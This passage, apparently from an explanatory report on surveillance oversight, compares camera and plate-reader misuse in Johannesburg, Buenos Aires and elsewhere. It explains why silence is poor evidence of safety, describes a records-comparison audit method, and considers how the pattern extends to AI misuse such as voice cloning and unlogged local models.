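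More legislation does not always protect people from surveillance. Bulelani Jili, a researcher at Georgetown University, warns in CMS's summary that governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance. The 2013 Act behind Hyderabad's cameras is an example.

### Why silence is poor evidence of safety

The United States has many known plate reader incidents, while no victim of a malicious watchlist entry has been named in Johannesburg. This difference doesn't show that Johannesburg's guards behave better.

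Suppose two networks each have 100 cases of misuse. In the first, logs, reporters and courts give each case a 20% chance of becoming public, so about 20 do. In the second, the chance is 1%, so on average one case becomes public, and there is a 37% chance that none does. If none does, the second network could truthfully report that it knew of no misuse.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *Democratising spy watching* (2026), a book on intelligence surveillance in eight southern African countries, finds that official overseers typically lack the power and resources to do their job, so members of the public take it on by challenging secrecy and publicising abuses. How much the public learns then depends on how many journalists and campaigners a country has and how safely they can work.

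The Buenos Aires court compared the people in the system with the people the law allowed to be there. This method needs no victim to come forward, and it could work elsewhere. An inspector in Johannesburg, for example, could compare the plates on subscribers' private lists with police case numbers. A plate without a case number wouldn't prove misuse, but a firm with hundreds of such plates would need to explain them. The method works only if the operator keeps the records and nobody has erased them.

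### How far the pattern carries to other AI misuse

The falling cost of surveillance is the feature that carries over most easily from one case to another. Following someone used to take a team of watchers, so few people could be followed, and the same need for labour used to protect people's writing. Amnesty International found that Argentina's security ministry bought surveillance technology worth at least $1.2 million in 2024 and 2025. The purchases included drones, a licence for Clearview AI's face search, and Maltego, software that gathers and links information from social media and other sources. The $1.2 million is less than 0.3% of what Nigeria spent. The two countries' systems do different jobs, but a government can learn a great deal about people by searching what they have already put online, without building a camera network.

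Those purchases also depend on data that people shared for another purpose, as did NEC XON's matching of student protesters. Better software can make an old archive dangerous even if no one collects new data. For example, a company that keeps years of customer calls may have enough recordings of each person's voice for someone to imitate it. Deleting old data is therefore valuable for many kinds of records besides camera footage.

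AI models can also be used without a record, depending on how people get access to them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can log requests and look for abuse, as Flock can with searches. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can do so without leaving any record with its developer. Outsiders would then have no record to check, as with Project NOLA's unrecorded alerts.

Camera networks also differ from much AI misuse because cameras stand in fixed places where people can see them. In October 2025, Amnesty International and local groups used Google Street View to map cameras within eight blocks of Argentina's Congress, even though the city would not disclose their locations. Street View could not show the ministry's Clearview licence, and Amnesty International relied on procurement documents for its account of the purchases. Johannesburg's roads agency could also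 delay Vumacam because putting up a pole requires a permit, unlike running a model on a laptop.

Camera networks also tend to have a known operator with customers and property, which allowed regulators to act against Mercadona and Bunnings. A fraudster who clones a voice may be anonymous and in another country. Of the six cases, Mexico's criminal groups come closest to this kind of misuse because they use cheap equipment, hide their ownership and have no interest in following the law, but soldiers could still take their cameras down from the poles.
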